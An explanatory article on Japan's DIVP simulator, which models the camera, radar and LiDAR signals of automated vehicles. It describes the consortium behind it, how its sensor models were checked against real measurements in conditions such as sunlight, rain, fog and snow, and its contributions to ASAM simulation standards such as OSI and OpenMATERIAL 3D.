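# Japan's Driving Intelligence Validation Platform (DIVP): simulating camera, radar and LiDAR to test automated driving

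## What is DIVP, and who built it?

The Driving Intelligence Validation Platform (DIVP) is a Japanese simulator for testing automated vehicles. A consortium of universities and companies led by Kanagawa Institute of Technology built the simulator and shares its name. The simulator computes the signals that a vehicle's camera, radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) would produce in a virtual scene. Engineers can feed those signals to the software that drives the car. Japan's Cabinet Office funded the work from 2018 to 2022, and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) has funded it since.

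An automated vehicle has to cope with low sun, heavy rain, worn lane markings and people who step out from behind parked vans. Developers have mostly checked this by driving real cars, which takes a very long time and still leaves gaps. On a public road, testers cannot choose the conditions or repeat the same rain with a different camera, so they cannot easily judge whether the vehicle is safe enough in them. Hosaka and Kimura (2023), in *Technological Development and Education for Enhanced Safety (Overview)*, give this as the main reason why the Cabinet Office, where both worked, turned to simulation. Near-collisions are also too dangerous to stage.

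Simulators for automated driving already existed, but most were used to check the control software. These simulators give the driving software a list of every object in the scene and its exact position, which engineers call the ground truth. This is enough to test whether a car brakes in time for a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, but not whether the camera would have picked the pedestrian out against a setting sun, because the pedestrian is on the list either way. Real accidents suggest that this matters. In the final report of SIP-adus, the government programme that paid for DIVP, DIVP's leader Hideo Inoue points to US accident investigations in which sensors had missed an object, or software had failed to recognise an object that the sensors had detected.

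The consortium reduced driving safety to two questions, roughly whether the vehicle can see an object and whether it will hit it. DIVP's *Driving Intelligence Validation Platform Research Result Report FY2018-2022* describes separate scenarios, tools and measures for each. For the first question, sensor experts list the physical conditions in which a type of sensor tends to fail, which the project calls sensing weaknesses. A physical simulation reproduces these conditions, and the score is how well the software recognises what is there. For the second, analysts draw traffic situations from accident data. Exact vehicle positions are sufficient as input, and the score is the margin left before a collision.

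DIVP concentrated on whether an automated car can see an object. That affects whether the car can stop in time, because a car that recognises a pedestrian at 20 metres instead of 40 has less distance to stop. The consortium later proposed a two-stage evaluation that links the two questions: it first measures what the sensors can recognise, then tests whether a vehicle with that ability avoids a collision.

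### The programme and the consortium

The Cross-ministerial Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP) is a Cabinet Office programme for research that spans ministries and runs from basic science to usable results. Automated driving was one of its themes in the first phase, from 2014, and in the second, from 2018 to 2022. The second-phase theme was called "Automated Driving for Universal Services" (SIP-adus). NEDO, the government's agency for energy and industrial technology, managed the second phase and commissioned DIVP, which began at the end of 2018. Inoue, a professor at Kanagawa Institute of Technology, led the research and development.

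In *Driving Intelligence Validation Platform*, Inoue (2019) compared the project to weather forecasting, which he said relies on physical models, computing power and accumulated data. DIVP would work on the first two. It left traffic-flow scenarios to a parallel METI project and wrote the scenarios that test recognition, but made sure that its platform could run both kinds.

Ten organisations started the work. The table follows NEDO's *仮想空間での自動走行評価環境整備手法の開発* (2020), the project's report for fiscal year 2019.

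| Founding member | Part of the work |
|---|---|
| Kanagawa Institute of Technology | Project leadership, evaluation of the simulator, risk-prediction model |
| Ritsumeikan University | Basic driving model |
| Mitsubishi Precision | Virtual roads and objects, scenario editor |
| SOLIZE Engineering | Scenario editor, as subcontractor to Mitsubishi Precision |
| SOKEN | Measurements of surfaces and of real sensors |
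| Sony Semiconductor Solutions | Camera model, up to the raw image data |
| Hitachi Automotive Systems (later Hitachi Astemo) | Camera reference model |
| Denso | Radar reference model |
| Pioneer Smart Sensing Innovations | LiDAR reference model |
| Nihon Unisys (later BIPROGY) | Interfaces between the modules, simulation platform |

Ritsumeikan finished its part in DIVP in February 2021, Denso in June and Hitachi Astemo in September. Toyota Technical Development, the car-parts maker U-Shin and Toyota Technological Institute, a university, joined in March of that year. The usual description of DIVP as three universities and ten companies therefore counts everyone who ever took part. Going by these dates, DIVP never had more than twelve members at once. SIP-adus' *Safety Assurance*, a web page, also lists twelve members as of April 2021, though it still includes Ritsumeikan and omits U-Shin.

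Of the newcomers, Toyota Technical Development worked on the database of sensing weaknesses and on the ground-truth output, and Toyota Technological Institute used the simulator to develop detection methods for radar. Denso, which had started the radar model, left well before the project ended. DIVP was a project of suppliers and software firms. No carmaker belonged to the consortium, but Hideaki Sato, a Toyota Motor engineer, helped from outside with international cooperation.

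### One scene, from scenario to brakes

To simulate a pedestrian in a dark coat crossing in front of a car at dusk, DIVP starts with a scenario that describes the road, the car's speed and path, when the pedestrian steps off the kerb, the time of day and the weather. The simulator reads road layouts and movements in the file formats of ASAM, an international association for vehicle-testing standards, so a scenario written for another simulator need not be rewritten from scratch.

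The environment model turns this description into a place with physical properties. Inoue divides it into five parts:

- road users and other objects
- fixed structures around the road
- the road surface
- the surroundings, such as sunlight, rain and fog
- the boundary between the air and the sensor, for instance a wet windscreen

The model calculates the sun's position from the time, latitude and longitude. At dusk, the sun is low and the car's headlights are on. The model also includes data on how the coat, the asphalt and the white lines each reflect.

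The next part is the propagation model, which uses ray tracing to follow light or radio waves through the scene. It has separate versions for visible light (camera), millimetre-length radio waves (radar) and near-infrared light (LiDAR). For the camera, light from the sun and the headlights hits the coat, which reflects some of it. Haze or rain scatters part of the reflected light, and the rest passes through the windscreen to the lens. Radar and LiDAR emit their own signals, so the model also has to trace the outward path of those signals.

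The sensor model simulates what happens once light reaches the sensor. For a camera, it models the lens, the conversion of light into an electrical signal and the first processing of that signal, then outputs the raw data a real camera would deliver. DIVP calls this output "perception" and uses "recognition" for what software then identifies in it. If the coat and the road behind it are almost equally dark in the raw image, any recognition software will struggle to tell them apart, a difficulty that a ground-truth simulator does not reproduce.

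Users can supply their own recognition software. The simulator can also output the ground truth for checking that software's results: the position, orientation and speed of every road user, along with traffic lights and lane lines. The driving software never receives this data.

Finally, the driving software combines the sensor results, plans a path and commands the brakes, and a vehicle model computes where the car goes. When the new position feeds back into the scene, the simulation is called a closed loop. Errors early in the chain then affect how the car moves. If the software recognises the pedestrian half a second late at 50 km/h, the car travels about seven metres further before it starts to brake.

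Users can replace most parts of this chain with their own models. This design was a deliberate response to NEDO's complaints that users of existing simulators could not tell how closely the results matched reality and could not swap in the sensor they wanted to test. The first release, in November 2019, used the same flexibility to combine DIVP's early radar and LiDAR models with camera images that still came from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

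More precise simulation takes more computing time, and the consortium knew from the start that it could not reproduce the entire chain in fine physical detail at a realistic cost. It therefore planned two kinds of simulation. A light "functional" one would run a whole driving system in real time, while a heavy "physical" one would reproduce sensor failures but run more slowly and have fewer connections to the rest of the car. The dusk scene described here needs the physical kind.

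### The scenario editor and its measured surfaces

Users build such scenes in the SDM Generator (Space Design Model Generator), an editor from Mitsubishi Precision. They can draw a road or import one, then add markings, signs and buildings. They can also make the lane lines patchy, since faded paint is a known problem for cameras. They place the cars and people, set the events that trigger each movement, or load the satellite-positioning log of a real drive.

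The less usual function lets the user assign a "DIVP material" to each object, such as a coat, a kerb or a car door. A DIVP material is a file of reflection properties that the consortium measured from samples, using separate instruments for visible light, near-infrared light and millimetre waves. A 3D model made for a film or a game has colours that look right to people, but simulating radar requires data on how materials such as a bumper's plastic reflect radio waves.

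SOKEN, which made these measurements, had mixed results in its first full year. Its radar instrument agreed with theory to within 0.5 decibels, and its optical instrument measured diffuse reflection to within 5%. But its measurements of infrared retroreflection, the return of light straight back towards its source, missed the 5% target, and SOKEN had to redesign the lenses. In the meantime, the simulator used optical data from a simpler device. The first set of materials covered only asphalt, white line paint and white car paint for the camera, and asphalt, car metal, bumper plastic and guardrails for the radar. The library has grown since, but each new kind of surface still has to be measured before the simulator can credibly represent it.

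### Testing with software and hardware in the loop

Early in a car's development, engineers may have only a mathematical model of the driving function, or a first version of its code, to connect to the simulator. These tests are called model-in-the-loop and software-in-the-loop, and DIVP intended them as preliminary checks during development. Later, engineers can connect a physical camera or control unit (hardware-in-the-loop), and finally a complete car (vehicle-in-the-loop).

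By March 2023 the consortium had connected camera and radar recognition software to DIVP through Simulink, a widely used modelling program, and run them together as a closed loop. It had also moved simulations to cloud computers, which can run many scenarios in parallel. In one example with Euro NCAP tests, this made the work 13 times faster.

Testing real sensor hardware is difficult because the sensor has to be shown a scene that does not exist. For cameras, the consortium built a wide spherical screen onto which the simulated scene is projected. The real camera films the screen and replaces the sensor model, while DIVP still simulates the environment and the light. The consortium had completed this set-up for a single camera and compared its output with the camera's normal output. It was still considering a version for stereo cameras. It was also working with German partners to build equivalent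 rigs for radar, in which a device sends artificial echoes to the sensor.

### What existed by March 2023

The virtual places are copies of real ones, so the same test can be run in both. The first was Jtown, the Japan Automobile Research Institute's test site for automated driving, which has mock city streets and an area for testing in rain, fog and glare. A survey vehicle with a dense laser scanner recorded it at a horizontal resolution of one centimetre, compared with six in SIP's first phase. The consortium also modelled a large indoor rainfall facility. After the test tracks, which it called virtual proving grounds, it modelled public roads, which it called "community grounds". These were in Tokyo's Odaiba waterfront district and the neighbouring Aomi and Ariake areas, and on the C1, the inner ring of the city's Metropolitan Expressway.

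Odaiba was a practical choice because other SIP teams were driving automated cars there and could report what went wrong. On one stretch, a heat-reflecting road coating returned laser light much as white paint does, so the LiDAR failed to detect the lane lines. The virtual district includes that stretch, so developers elsewhere can test their own software on it.

The places came with two packages of ready-made scenarios. The assessment package holds 30 scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety. Nine involve pedestrians, five involve cyclists, four involve motorcyclists, four involve other cars, and eight test lane-keeping functions. In one scenario, a child runs out from behind parked vehicles, timed so that the middle of the car's front would hit the child if the car didn't brake. The consortium had finished 80% of the existing protocols by the end of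 fiscal 2021, according to SIP-adus (2022), and completed the rest the following year. The package also covers automated lane-keeping systems (ALKS), which steer and keep distance on motorways, with scenarios such as another car cutting in ahead.

The Odaiba package collects conditions that sensors handle poorly: backlight, the heat-reflecting coating, faded lines, tunnels and rain. Snow was also planned, but the consortium had not reproduced it convincingly and carried it over as a major goal for fiscal 2023. The packages also left open how many scenarios a safety assessment needs, as Inoue noted in the final report. By then, V-Drive Technologies, a BIPROGY subsidiary, was already selling the simulator.

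## How does DIVP model each sensor, and how closely does it match the real one?

To check consistency, DIVP's main test of quality, engineers point a real sensor at a scene, simulate the same sensor in a virtual copy of that scene, and compare the outputs. They mostly compare raw output, because recognition software can hide or exaggerate errors in the simulated physics.

### From the laboratory to the public road

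The consortium tested simple targets first and traffic later. For radar, the simplest target was a corner reflector, a metal shape that reflects radio waves straight back to their source. Engineers checked how its echo weakened with distance in free space, then above a road surface, where some of the waves also bounce off the asphalt. Next, they measured a car, a truck, a motorcycle and a pedestrian dummy from all sides. After that they tested movement, such as a car approaching a stationary one or cutting into the lane. The camera tests began with a white board and colour charts, and the LiDAR tests with standard reflecting plates.

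The consortium compared its simulations with measurements first in the laboratory, then on test tracks, and finally in Odaiba and on the C1 expressway. It also used a rainfall facility and a winter proving ground in Hokkaido. When the two differed, engineers traced the gap to the environment, propagation or sensor model and asked the team behind that model to fix it. The consortium did most of this checking itself, and the company that built a model often supplied the comparison, as Sony did for the camera.

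The DIVP Consortium's *Research Result Report FY2018-2022* lists more than 90 check items, each with a test method and a criterion. The criteria vary in strictness. For a white line in daylight, the simulated red, green and blue values must equal the real ones. For a worn line, recognition software must miss it as often in simulation as in reality. For an object reflected in a puddle, the note beside the criterion records only that the false recognition also occurred in the simulation.

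### Camera

A camera measures how much light reaches each pixel through red, green and blue filters. SIP-adus explains that DIVP computes the incoming light as a spectrum instead of as screen colours because an image chip responds to wavelengths differently from the human eye. The consortium also modelled the rolling shutter (the chip reads its rows one after another, which distorts fast-moving objects) and sensitivity to near-infrared light.

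DIVP reproduced sensing problems including backlight, headlight flare, dark tunnels with a bright exit, puddles and shiny surfaces, motion blur, and raindrops and moving wipers on the windscreen.

In sunny weather, simulated objects were between 0.9 and 1.2 times as bright as in the real camera's image. The English edition of the final report has "0.9 ~ 1.2 times brighter", which would mean roughly double, but the figures are clearly ratios in NEDO's Japanese edition. Inoue (2020), in *Virtual validation platform development for Automated Driving Safety Assurance*, had already reported a deviation of 20%, which he considered good enough for testing sensors because real cameras vary by about as much.

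At night the ratio rose to between 1.1 and 1.4. To find out how much of this error came from the camera model, Sony ran a simpler test at Jtown. Engineers placed a matt reflector, which scatters light evenly in all directions, five metres in front of a car and lit it with the high beams. The simulation used the measured light pattern of those headlights. Averaged over four areas of the image, the simulated signal was 1.21 times the real one for red, 1.09 for green and 1.13 for blue, so the simulated reflector was too bright and slightly too red. Sony concluded that the camera simulation is accurate to about 20% when the data on lamps and surfaces are good. This implies that much of the remaining night-time error comes from the scene data.

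Every night-time ratio is above 1, so the simulated camera receives more light than the real one would. At night, the signal is weak compared with the chip's electrical noise, so the extra light may let the software detect a pedestrian in simulation whom it would miss on a real road.

Two other results are less exact. Simulated motion blur grew with speed, as it does in reality. In a trial with AD-URBAN, a Japanese automated-driving project led by Kanazawa University, rain worsened recognition in the same way in simulation and on the road, and the consortium marked the item as done. A year later, however, a status table in the DIVP Consortium's *2023年度 DIVPプロジェクト成果報告* (2024) listed the camera's rain model as not yet checked for consistency.

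### LiDAR

A LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their return. Each return becomes a point with a distance, a direction and an intensity, and together the points outline the surroundings. Laser light is easier to model than radio waves because it travels in a narrow beam. DIVP models rotating scanners with 16 and 128 channels, as well as a type that steers its beam with a tiny moving mirror.

DIVP reproduces several effects that cause problems for LiDAR. Black cars are hard to detect because dark paint reflects little infrared light. A puddle can act as a mirror, making a second car appear beneath the road in the sensor's data. Raindrops weaken the pulse and reflect some of it back early, which creates false points in empty air. Drops on the sensor's window add noise. DIVP also reproduces the heat-reflecting road coating at Odaiba.

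The most fully documented LiDAR test concerns sunlight. Like the LiDAR, the sun emits infrared light, which reflects off the target into the sensor and makes each distance reading less certain. The DIVP Consortium placed a target on a test course at ten-metre intervals from 10 to 80 metres and measured the light that fell on it. It recorded data on clear days between 10:00 and 15:00, with the sun behind the LiDAR, and again after sunset for comparison. It then simulated the same conditions.

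The simulation reproduced the average distance very well but the noise only moderately well. The simulated mean range error differed from the real one by at most 0.38%, against a limit of 5%. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the readings scatter, differed by at most 16.4%, against a limit of 20%. The test did not include the harsher case of the sun shining directly into the sensor.

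For rain, the consortium compared the simulation with measurements of how much the signal weakened and what share of the points were false. Both changed with rainfall in the simulation as they did in the measurements.

### Radar

A radar sends out radio waves and analyses the echoes. The delay gives the distance to an object, the change in frequency gives its speed towards or away from the sensor, and small differences between the echoes at each receiving antenna give its direction. SIP-adus calls radar the most difficult of the three sensors to model. The waves are about four millimetres long, and echoes from different parts of one car can reinforce or cancel each other.

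DIVP uses three methods, depending on the object:

- For cars and people it uses physical optics, which estimates how each part of a surface scatters the wave.
- For buildings and roads it uses geometric optics, which treats the waves as straight rays that bounce as if off a mirror.
- To save time, it can give an object a radar cross-section, a stored value for how strongly the object reflects.

Many radar weaknesses come from indirect echoes. In a tunnel, waves can bounce off the wall on their way to or from the car ahead, so the radar detects a car where there is none. The consortium reproduced these ghost cars, as well as echoes from rain, guardrails, manhole covers and other cars' radars. It also reproduced the extra frequency shifts caused by turning tyres and swinging arms and legs.

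For ordinary vehicles, simulated echo strength was on average within 5 decibels (dB) of the measured strength. In the tunnel, the ghosts appeared in the right places, and their peaks were also within 5 dB. The estimate of how much rain weakens the signal was off by less than 20%. For overhead structures such as gantries, the model worked only for some shapes.

A decibel figure is hard to judge by itself, but the radar equation turns it into a distance. In simplified form, the received power is

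P = K × σ / R⁴

where R is the distance, σ is the radar cross-section, and K combines the transmitted power, the antennas and the wavelength. Power falls with the fourth power of distance because the wave spreads out on the way there and again on the way back.

A 5 dB error is not small for an object near the limit of radar detection. It changes the echo's power by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2, and the detection range by the fourth root of that, about 1.33. For a car that a real radar can just detect at 100 metres, a simulated echo that is 5 dB too strong would extend the range to 133 metres, and one that is 5 dB too weak would cut it to 75 metres. At 100 km/h, covering the extra 33 metres takes about 1.2 seconds. The consortium did not publish this calculation, and real detection also depends on noise and signal processing.

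The good tunnel result did not automatically carry over to new places. When engineers prepared more road maps, the simulated mirror images in guardrails and tunnel walls were too strong, according to the DIVP Consortium's *令和7年度「無人自動運転等のCASE対応に向けた実証・支援事業（仮想空間での自動運転安全性評価環境の構築）」_2025年度成果報告* (2026). New measurements showed that a guardrail reflects less than an ideal metal would and that its mirror image is faint, at about −20 dB. The team corrected the reflectivity and documented its methods to avoid repeating the error in future maps. Toyota Technological Institute had a similar problem in fiscal 2023, when the simulated guardrail echoes on a quickly built map of a public road fluctuated and did not match measurements from a car.

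### The motorcycle beside the truck

A truck reflects far more radar power than a motorcycle. If the two are close together, the truck's echo can mask the motorcycle's, so the radar detects only one object. This could cause a collision, for instance if an automated car changes lanes into the apparently empty space.

The DIVP Consortium first reproduced the effect in a laboratory, using a large corner reflector to represent the truck and a small one to represent the motorcycle. Engineers moved the small reflector away from the radar in half-metre steps. They could distinguish its echo at 8.5 and 9 metres, but at 9.5 metres the large reflector's echo masked it. The simulation gave the same result at each distance.

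They then parked a real truck and a real motorcycle on a test course. The motorcycle's echo was missing when the rear ends of the two vehicles were level. It flickered when the motorcycle was half a metre along the road from that position, and was steady from one metre. These measurements showed when the failure occurs, but the simulation had been shown to match reality only for the reflectors. To simulate the actual vehicles, the consortium still had to build the scenario and model how this truck and motorcycle reflect the signal.

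### The spacing of rays

The accuracy of a simulated echo also depends on how closely the rays are spaced. A real radio wave covers the whole surface of an object, whereas ray tracing samples that surface at separate points. The rays leave the sensor at fixed angles and spread apart, so fewer hit a car farther away.

If the rays are half a degree apart, for example, the gap between neighbouring rays is 44 centimetres at 50 metres and 70 centimetres at 80 metres. At 80 metres, only two or three rays hit the width of a car, and they may miss the edges and corners that return most of the power, so the simulated echo can be too weak. By the fourth-power rule, losing half of the returning power shortens the simulated radar's range by about 16%, for instance from 100 to 84 metres.

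Spacing rays more closely takes more computing time, since halving the angle between them in both directions quadruples their number. The DIVP Consortium's *令和6年度「無人自動運転等のCASE対応に向けた実証・支援事業（仮想空間での自動運転安全性評価環境の構築）」_2024年度成果報告* (2025) reports that a 30-second scene with 23 sensors took about 21 hours on three workstations with ten graphics processors. Later work cut the time for camera images by 70% to 90%, but users still have to choose between speed and detail for radar. For city scenes, Furukawa Electric, a subcontractor in the METI-funded project, used fewer rays and raised the power of each to compensate.

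### 4D imaging radar

Conventional car radars measure distance, speed and horizontal direction. A 4D radar also measures height, so it can help distinguish a bridge over the road from a stationary vehicle in the road. "Imaging" radars also have many more antenna channels, which lets them separate objects that are close together. For example, a radar with 12 transmitting and 16 receiving antennas can process the 192 transmitter-receiver pairs as if each were a separate antenna.

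Kanagawa Institute of Technology developed a general radar model that users can adapt to different products. Its developers had trouble finding out which techniques manufacturers would adopt, and at one point planned to support three. By March 2026 they had finished a version for radars with up to 256 channels and built a prototype for about 2,000 channels.

Furukawa Electric modelled its own prototype radar because the team could not find a suitable commercial product. Engineers mounted three of these radars on a car and drove it through Odaiba. A single radar image was too blurred for a useful comparison, so they combined many into a map of the roadside and removed the surrounding traffic. They did the same in the simulation and judged that the two maps agreed well.

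This comparison supports using the model to map fixed structures. It is weaker evidence than the decibel figures for ordinary radar, because the team compared the maps by their overall appearance. Furukawa also found that the standard materials reflected too much from the ground and too little from kerbs in places, and suggested that users adjust these materials. Adjustments made for Odaiba may not work elsewhere.

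### Nine ways in which recognition fails

In fiscal 2022 the consortium checked nine types of recognition failure, drawn from tests on public roads and a guideline from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA). It counted eight as verified, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Only three of the eight had new experiments: sunlight noise in LiDAR, the motorcycle beside the truck, and strong radar reflections from road signs. For the other five, including overexposed camera images and weak echoes from vehicles at an angle, the DIVP Consortium wrote "Similar verified". The Japanese wording means it had already done a similar check.

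In the road-sign experiment, engineers tilted a sign in front of a radar and measured the reflection. The reflection was strongest at a tilt of about seven degrees, when the sign faced the radar squarely. When they moved one metre to the side, the tilt made no difference, because most of the reflection came from a horizontal pole. The experiment explained when signs cause trouble, but it did not compare the measurements with the simulator.

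The unverified item was camera images with low contrast or little fine detail. To reproduce them, the consortium needed better models of fog and of the water and snow that wheels throw up.

### Fog, snow and spray since 2023

In March 2023, the camera's fog model took too long to compute, the LiDAR spray model was unfinished, and snow had not yet been modeled. A year later, the DIVP Consortium had built models of falling snow for all three sensors but had not compared them with measurements. Its report is inconsistent about the LiDAR fog model. A table marks the model as checked, but the summary lists the check as planned for the following year.

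That check took two attempts. In 2024 engineers put a Velodyne LiDAR in a fog chamber with a visibility of 40 metres, but they collected too little data and had to plan another test, as the DIVP Consortium's *DIVP 報告資料* (2024) records. The early data did allow a comparison with theory. If visibility V is the distance at which 5% of the light remains, the share that survives the trip to a target at distance R and back is 0.05^(2R/V). The DIVP Consortium published these values:

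| Distance to target | Measured share of signal left | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 70% | 64% |
| 4.5 m | 42% | 51% |
| 6.5 m | 38% | 38% |

The values roughly agree, but only over a few metres. By the same formula, just 5% of the signal would return from a target 20 metres away, which is a much more important distance for a moving car.

After a second experiment in February 2025, BIPROGY revised its simulation of the false points that fog produces. Their positions, and how their number changes with visibility, now follow the same trend as in the chamber, though the curves still differ visibly. BIPROGY attributes this partly to the measurements, which it had to correct by hand because the fog's density kept changing.

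Snow took more preparation, and engineers first drove through snowy regions to find the problems it caused. An off-the-shelf recognition program misidentified heaps of snow as cars and missed a white car against a white background. The LiDAR registered snowflakes as a cloud of points, and sunlight reflected from the snow blinded it in one direction.

The team then measured snow samples in a room kept at 0 °C. Fresh snow scatters light evenly, while icy snow can reflect it like a mirror. For radar, snow behaved like a smooth, uniform material, so the simulator's existing formula was adequate. A further calculation for snow on a road also matched measurements closely. It includes interference between the echoes from the top and bottom of the snow layer. Wet snow weakened the signal more than dry snow did.

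The DIVP Consortium used these data to complete models of snow-covered roads for all three sensors, including icy and slushy wheel tracks. The reflection data for these roads are well supported, but the evidence for the finished scenes is weaker because the comparison with real roads consists of side-by-side images. No sensor had a spray model in March 2024, and the March 2026 list of completed weather models includes rain, fog and snow but not spray.

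When a camera is mounted outside the car, drops settle directly on its lens. The developers could not obtain the lens specifications, so they imitated the look of the drops with a blurring effect. In daytime experiments, drops up to 0.6 millimetres across had little effect on recognition. At night, oncoming headlights produced flare. The consortium has not yet validated the simulated drops against these experiments.

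### The checklist in 2026

By March 2026 the consortium had reorganised its checks into a list of 88 items, intended as evidence for authorities that approve automated vehicles. It excluded items it no longer considered relevant to the simulator's credibility and sorted the list by kind of evidence. "Principle" checks compare a sensor's basic performance with known values, "formula" checks concern physical effects that the simulator describes with equations, and "scene" checks test performance in realistic situations.

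| Group | Items | Principle | Formula | Scene | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, basic | 12 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Camera, weaknesses | 27 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| LiDAR, basic | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| LiDAR, weaknesses | 18 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Radar, basic | 10 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Radar, weaknesses | 15 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 2 |

DIVP focuses mainly on sensing weaknesses, which account for 60 of the 88 items. The consortium assigned scene checks to 21 of these and formula checks to 18, and excluded the other 21. It excluded 12 of the camera's 27 weaknesses, more than for any other sensor.

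## What part has DIVP played in ASAM and other standards?

Suppose a supplier in Japan builds a virtual road sign and measures how its surface reflects visible light, infrared light and radar waves. A carmaker in Germany wants to use the sign in a different simulator. The shape will probably transfer intact, since most 3D programs can read a few common file types, but the measurements may not, because each simulator has had its own way of storing surface data. The German simulator may then show the sign in the right colours but lack data on how strongly it reflects a laser pulse, so the carmaker's engineers would have to measure the sign again or guess.

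The simulation also needs a road beside the sign, a car that drives past it and a sensor model that can read the rays the sign reflects. Data for each of these may pass from one company's program to another's, and ASAM publishes formats for most of these exchanges. DIVP adopted some of these formats unchanged and tried to extend or help create others.

| Format | What it describes | DIVP's part |
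|---|---|---|
| OpenDRIVE | Road layouts | Adopted |
| OpenSCENARIO | Events and movements | Adopted |
| OpenCRG | Fine shape of the road surface | Adopted |
| Open Simulation Interface (OSI) | Data passed between parts of a simulation | Adopted, and proposed additions |
| OpenMATERIAL 3D | Shapes and surface properties of objects | Helped to write |

### The formats DIVP adopted

OpenDRIVE and OpenSCENARIO are older than DIVP. Marius Dupuis, co-founder of the German simulation company VIRES, co-wrote the original versions and managed their transfer to ASAM in 2018. DIVP reads both formats, so it can use the traffic scenarios that SAKURA, a Japanese project, derives from recorded traffic.

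These scenarios are incomplete for DIVP's purposes because OpenSCENARIO has no way to describe a car's sensors. Mitsubishi Precision therefore gave the scenario editor a function that mounts the sensors automatically and assigns 3D models and materials to the objects.

A shared format also doesn't guarantee that a file will work. The DIVP Consortium examined OpenDRIVE maps from four outside producers, and all four needed corrections. The map of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, had distorted geometry, and another map defined the direction of travel in an unusual way. Mitsubishi Precision later made about 20 improvements to how its editor imports such files.

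### VIVID, the cooperation with Germany

DIVP did most of its early work on shared interfaces in VIVID, its research cooperation with the German project VIVALDI. Germany's research ministry funded VIVALDI, and the Technical University of Ilmenau coordinated it. Its partners included the car-parts maker Continental and Kempten University of Applied Sciences. Members of both projects described the results in a white paper, *VIVID* (Aust, Amano and colleagues, 2023).

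VIVID had four numbered teams:

- Team 1 discussed, among other things, the interface to radar test benches.
- Team 2 worked on the environment model, including materials and sensing weaknesses.
- Team 3 worked on sensor models, in separate groups for camera, LiDAR and radar. The white paper counts these groups individually and so arrives at six teams.
- Team 4 compared methods of safety assurance and looked for ways to measure the quality of a simulation.

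The camera group began by passing DIVP's ray-traced light data to the German simulator. Engineers converted the data from the message format of ROS, a widely used robotics toolkit, to OSI. They had to modify the data several times before the import worked.

The group then tested the exchange on a real traffic sign 60 centimetres across, which a car passed at about 40 km/h. The German side rebuilt DIVP's camera model in its own simulator, and the group simulated the same drive in both. One program estimated the distance to the sign from the images, and another identified the type of sign. The distance estimates followed similar patterns in the two simulators, and the identifications agreed reasonably well, though Aust and colleagues give no error figures. The result suggests that the model was transferred correctly, but it is weak evidence that the model is accurate, because two copies with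 the same fault would also agree.

For radar, the partners ran a scene in DIVP and reduced the result to a list of targets, each with a distance, relative speed and radar cross-section. After agreeing on units, time steps and coordinates, they used the German test bench to replay the list to a real radar of the type that DIVP had modelled.

They chose three static scenes and two with movement. In one, the real radar detected a car 30 metres ahead at the right distance, but the signal strength and noise did not match DIVP's simulation. Part of the noise came from reflections off the bench's own antennas. The bench also adds noise on purpose, because a radar that detects only a fixed object half a metre away registers this as dirt or a fault and switches to an error state. Such a bench is therefore suitable for testing whether a real car reacts to an obstacle in time, but not yet for checking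 the echo strengths that DIVP computes.

The partners also recorded how their approaches differed. DIVP's camera model simulates the physics of the image chip, while VIVALDI's imitates the camera's overall behaviour. DIVP ran the whole chain in software. VIVALDI put more emphasis on test benches with real sensors and whole cars, as a step between simulation and the test track. DIVP contributed more knowledge of cameras, and VIVALDI more of radar and LiDAR.

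### The proposals for OSI

The radar group wanted to exchange the rays themselves, not just a list of targets, and found that OSI could not carry them. It defined a new interface for both radar and LiDAR, with four kinds of data that OSI lacked:

- the points where a ray first and last hit something, since a wave that bounces off a guardrail returns from a different direction than it left in
- the length of the path, which determines the delay of the echo
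- the Doppler shift, from which the radar works out speed
- the Jones vector, which describes the wave's polarisation (the direction in which its electric field oscillates)

This kind of interface also protects trade secrets, because a radar maker can process rays from someone else's simulator without revealing its own algorithms.

According to Aust and colleagues, ASAM accepted the change request and integrated the interface into OSI. But their link leads to a separate development branch of the OSI code, not a numbered release, so there is stronger evidence that ASAM accepted the request than that it published the interface in the standard.

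There is less evidence of DIVP's contribution to the camera interface. The white paper describes camera interfaces as already standardised, and the DIVP Consortium lists an OSI camera interface among its milestones from the SIP years, but neither explains which parts of the standard came from DIVP.

By March 2024 the DIVP Consortium had connected several existing radar test benches to its simulator and proposed the interface to its German partners. It was still planning to propose the interface to ASAM.

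### OpenMATERIAL 3D

DIVP had more influence on the format for surfaces. In VIVID, the German and Japanese partners measured how plastics, rubber, wood and asphalt interact with radar waves. For rough materials, their values agreed well with each other and with published data. They attributed the remaining differences to the composition and roughness of the samples. The idea of a shared material format was not DIVP's alone, because OpenMATERIAL already existed, then as an open-source extension of a common 3D file format. The partners found that it lacked some of their materials. They published their data and agreed to propose materials to ASAM as a new subject for standardisation.

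ASAM's project began in February 2024. DIVP brought its own design, which it had drawn up because information about one object was scattered over several files and users had to open a model in a viewer to find out what it contained. DIVP asked for 3D shapes, material properties, a description of the contents, and the behaviour of parts such as lamps and wipers. The project left lamps and wipers out of the first version to keep the discussion manageable.

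The members first settled the file structure, then split into one group for geometry and another for materials. By December 2024, the DIVP Consortium reported that version 1.0 was nearly final and included the consortium's requests. ASAM released version 1.0 in April 2025.

In this format, the road sign becomes a set of linked files:

1. An asset file describes the sign and its contents.
2. A 3D file with the same name holds its shape.
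3. A mapping file connects the shape to its materials, either by the name of each material or by colour. In one example, pure red in the sign's image stands for red steel and white for white steel.
4. A material file for each kind of steel holds its properties and points to tables of measurements.

For cameras and LiDAR, the tables record how much light leaves the surface in each direction for each direction of incoming light. For radar, the format supports both methods that the VIVID partners had considered. Engineers can measure the reflection directly, which suits rough surfaces, or enter the material's electrical and magnetic properties and describe its roughness separately. The format also has entries for retroreflection, which matters for road signs, and for heat emission, density and elasticity.

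The DIVP Consortium says its main contributions were the separate files, the link by material name, and the storage of measurements by wavelength and sensor type. It calls version 1.0 the world's first standard of its kind.

BIPROGY then adapted the simulator. DIVP had stored some radar and camera properties in a field for custom data, which other companies' programs may not be able to read. BIPROGY moved these properties to the standard tables and compared the simulator's output before and after. The results matched for all three sensors, except that glass in camera images matched only approximately.

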